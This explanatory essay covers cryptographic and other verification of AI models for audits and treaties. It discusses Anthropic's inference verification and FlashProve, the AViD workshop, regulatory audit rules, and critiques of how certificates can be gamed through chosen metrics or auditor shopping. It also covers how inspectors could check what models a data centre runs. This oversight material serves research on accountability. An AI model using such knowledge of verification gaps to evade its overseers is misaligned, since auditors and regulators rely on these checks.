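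| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | For the Commission, an interface to the model or other technical means, including source code |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, within the year before use | Records of past applicants, or test data |
| SR 11-7, US guidance for banks (2011) | People independent of the model's developers | The model and its documentation, with less detail for models bought from vendors |

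The Digital Services Act requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platforms pay for the audits, but the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Since the auditor has a right to all relevant data, the platform has little justification for hiding its model from the auditor. A proof of inference could still help the auditor confirm that the model it examined is the one users get.

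The AI Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk uses, so a model that only decides claims may fall outside the list. The duties on listed uses were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to run evaluations with standardised methods and document their adversarial testing. If the Commission evaluates such a model through an interface, it can't confirm which model is answering, like any auditor who sends queries. Infobae reports that Anthropic lists four possible uses of FlashProve, including support for regulators who permit only approved models.

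A New York City law bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a recent bias audit. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 80% of men and 77% of women, the women's ratio is 0.96. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with poor figures still complies. Existing proof systems could easily prove the ratio calculation, since it needs only a few counts. But the data are usually records from employers that use the tool, and a proof would not correct a misleading selection of records.

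SR 11-7 asked banks to arrange "effective challenge" of their models by people with enough knowledge to criticise a model and enough influence to get it changed. A certificate can't provide this kind of challenge. But when a vendor wouldn't show a bank the code of the model it sold, the guidance told the bank to rely more on testing how the model responds to different inputs and on comparing it with other models. Such a vendor could usefully add a proof of the model's approval gap, the statistic that the fair-lending prototype calculates.

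Some legal duties are too vague for anyone to prove they have been met. *Position* (2026) examines seven governance frameworks, including the AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act, and argues that governments are beginning to demand evidence that current methods can't provide. Under the AI Act, for example, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, but the Act doesn't define how accurate their interpretation must be or how to check it. A platform can't prove that it complies with such a duty until someone turns the duty into a calculation.

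### What developers have promised and built

So far, developers and researchers have pushed for these proofs more than regulators have. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. On 19 October 2026, it reported that it had built one. The prototype runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's models and checks that outputs come from the expected weights. The company also began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault.

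Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could protect the integrity of its outputs and the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The change matters for audits because a digital signature shows only that a message came from someone who holds the signing key and that nobody altered it on the way. That helps Anthropic detect a compromised server or a dishonest employee, but an outsider who relied on it would have to trust Anthropic's keys and machines. The roadmap describes no check that customers or auditors can run themselves.

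FlashProve, published two weeks later, provides such a check, but only as a research prototype. It works only with mixture-of-experts models and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that how long a proof takes to produce might leak information about the weights. Ticong found no announcement that Anthropic would add FlashProve to its commercial services.

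Researchers have similar priorities. On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, another research organisation, gathered more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running received considerable attention because it appears feasible with current methods and has commercial value. Bing-Jyue Chen, of the University of Illinois, described how quickly the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs was falling. The workshop report describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

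The organisers and other funders offered grants and business support for this work. The report lists several open problems, including proving how much computation a training run used and building verification systems that don't require data centres to replace their hardware. Replacing hardware would be slow and expensive and might create new security risks.

### Would certificates replace fuller access?

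Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a conflict between laws that require auditable AI and companies' need to protect confidential data and proprietary models. They argue that this conflict weakens accountability. A proof can resolve the conflict when the disputed property is a calculation.

The usual commit-sample-prove order protects the developer's secrets but not the auditor's. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented ways to run an audit in which the developer keeps its model private and the auditor keeps its test questions private, even if those questions are classified.

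Certificates could weaken accountability if companies offer them in place of access that would reveal more. An auditor who holds the weights can search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave, retrain it slightly to expose abilities it doesn't normally show, and study its internal activity. Internal documents and interviews can reveal which tests are worth running. A certificate covers only the one property that the parties chose beforehand. If the insurer can satisfy a regulator with proof of a small gap between men and women, the regulator may never learn that the model denies anyone who has worked part-time.

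Under the AI Act's rules for biometric systems, the assessment body can demand the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. A company could therefore produce a certificate and argue that the body no longer needs the parameters.

Lawmakers could prevent this by accepting certificates only in addition to existing rights of access. Certificates and access can also support each other. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators. It has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get. In its roadmap, it also promises a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence. Even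 an evaluator with this much access can't easily tell whether the model it tested is the one being served. Help Net Security notes that FlashProve could help solve this problem.

The danger that proofs would displace auditors' existing rights therefore depends on how broad those rights are. They are broad under the Digital Services Act. For most high-risk systems under the AI Act, no outside auditor takes part, so even a narrow certificate would add something.

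### The argument of Paris, Moon and Guo

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) object to how researchers build these methods, as well as to how companies might use them. They argue that the whole body of cryptographic and statistical work on verifying claims about AI under limited access depends on shared assumptions that nobody has properly examined. These assumptions enter when researchers turn a complicated governance problem into something a computer can represent, which they must do before they can prove anything.

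Paris and colleagues find systematic fallacies in how existing methods take this step. They argue that these fallacies undermine the methods' validity and create loopholes for dishonest developers, which leads people to place unwarranted trust in the verification process.

In the insurer's case, the step turns "treats men and women alike" into "approval rates on this audit set differ by at most three percentage points". Someone has to choose approval rates rather than error rates, a limit of three points rather than one, and this year's claims rather than next year's. The cryptography doesn't protect these choices from manipulation. An insurer that makes them itself can look for a combination that its model passes. For example, the model could get a valid certificate by approving men and women at similar rates overall, even if it rejected most claims from women over 60.

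This criticism comes from within the field. Paris is writing a PhD on AI verifiability, with a particular interest in cryptographic techniques, and the supervisors include Moon, Guo and Couteau. Paris's paper on interactive proofs, written with Couteau and Melissaris, partly answers the criticism. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge that companies can manipulate an evaluation through the choice of data, metrics and hyperparameters (the settings that control training), and they don't present their protocols as a complete auditing system. The protocols show how much a company's help can save once somebody has settled the audit method.

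The reply is fair, but it leaves the hardest choices to regulators and standards bodies, which mostly haven't made them in the current rules. Conventional audits require the same choices. New York's bias audits, for example, use no cryptography but also reduce fairness to a ratio. A proof adds an appearance of certainty, which may discourage people from asking how the company chose the test.

Some loopholes can be fixed technically, such as by making the platform commit to its model before the auditor draws the data. But reordering the steps can't show that approval rates are the right measure of fairness. A regulator could at least take that choice away from the platform by publishing the metric and threshold beforehand and having someone else collect the data. Affected customers would also need a chance to challenge these choices. Paris and colleagues call for a more interdisciplinary approach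 that develops technical and non-technical processes together, without rejecting verification.

*Position* calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the claim goes further than the test evidence supports. A published proof largely removes the first weakness, because anyone can run the verifier. The second remains whenever a company presents a result on an audit set as proof that its model is safe.

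A single certificate can inform customers, journalists and regulators in several countries, which matters because outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how developers build their models. But it can also mislead all of them if it proves the wrong property. They could find that mistake more easily if the certificate stated its metric, threshold and data source in plain language.

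### Who pays, and who chooses the test

One reason to make the platform pay is that it may need the certificate to deploy its model or sell access to it, as Couteau and colleagues point out.

Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* criticises proposals for licensed private organisations to certify AI developers, who would receive partial protection from liability in return. It uses credit-rating agencies to show how badly such an arrangement can fail. Before the financial crash of 2008, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but refusing a top rating would have lost them business immediately. The penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival.

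A proof would remove some of the discretion that made this possible. The rating agencies sold judgements that nobody could show to be false by running a program. A correct verifier rejects a false statement no matter who is paying, and a second auditor can check the result.

The insurer could still shop for an auditor who accepts an easier statement. One auditor might insist on a pass mark of 3% and a fresh national sample, while another accepts 7% and claims from the region where the model does best. Both could issue valid certificates for "accuracy". A rule against fees that depend on the result, like the one in the Digital Services Act, doesn't stop the insurer from choosing the second auditor. Scholl's objection therefore still applies to the choice of test, even if it no longer applies to the calculation. The regulator could instead set the test and assign auditors, with platforms paying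 through a levy.

### Proofs between states

Governments that don't trust one another might also want proofs about AI. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that OpenAI has discussed a coordinated slowdown at "critical junctures", and that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer to slow down collectively. A company or country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so each would want evidence that the others were slowing down too, but none would give a rival its model weights to provide that evidence.

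Suppose a treaty allowed a data centre to run only approved models, and inspectors had a complete log of its replies. If 1% of the replies came from a forbidden model, asking for proofs of 459 randomly chosen replies would give inspectors a 99% chance of detecting it, however long the log was. At FlashProve's rate, with 1,024 tokens per request, those proofs would take about 71 minutes on one GPU, plus 39 minutes per approved model to commit to its weights. The data centre would have to serve the integer version of its models and keep every request short, which frontier services don't do today.

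Ensuring that the log is complete is harder than producing the proofs, because a state could leave replies out or run a forbidden model on undeclared machines and every proof would still be valid. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, an essay in favour of verification between powerful actors, recommends zero-knowledge proofs for confidential data that are small in volume, readable by an algorithm and already known to be authentic. Records of a frontier training run are enormous, and a rival would dispute their authenticity. While proofs are this expensive and limited, an honest state would also have good reasons to refuse them, so refusing even harmless verification is weaker evidence of guilt than the essay's title suggests.

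Designs meant for rivals start by capturing the evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taps that record the traffic between machines. Its tentative first choice is to evaluate the recordings in facilities with no connection to outside networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B, if and when they mature". The design does not require a chip that both sides trust.

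The AViD report similarly concludes that evidence from trusted chips alone probably won't be enough when they sit inside a hostile state's own data centre, so inspectors would also need measurements from outside, such as power consumption. These give a rough picture of what the machines are doing, which can be an advantage because it exposes fewer commercial secrets. Current confidential-computing hardware also generally can't handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

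Many of these approaches aren't ready to deploy at scale, as the AViD report acknowledges, and the zero-knowledge design for frontier training runs still consists mainly of calculations. For now, cryptographic proofs can't support a treaty on frontier AI by themselves. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more hopeful about verification in general. He argues that near-term research and government action can make future agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk. But he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Inspectors would have to find and examine equipment that its owner can move and has strong reasons to hide, and a proof about the software would not give them access to it.
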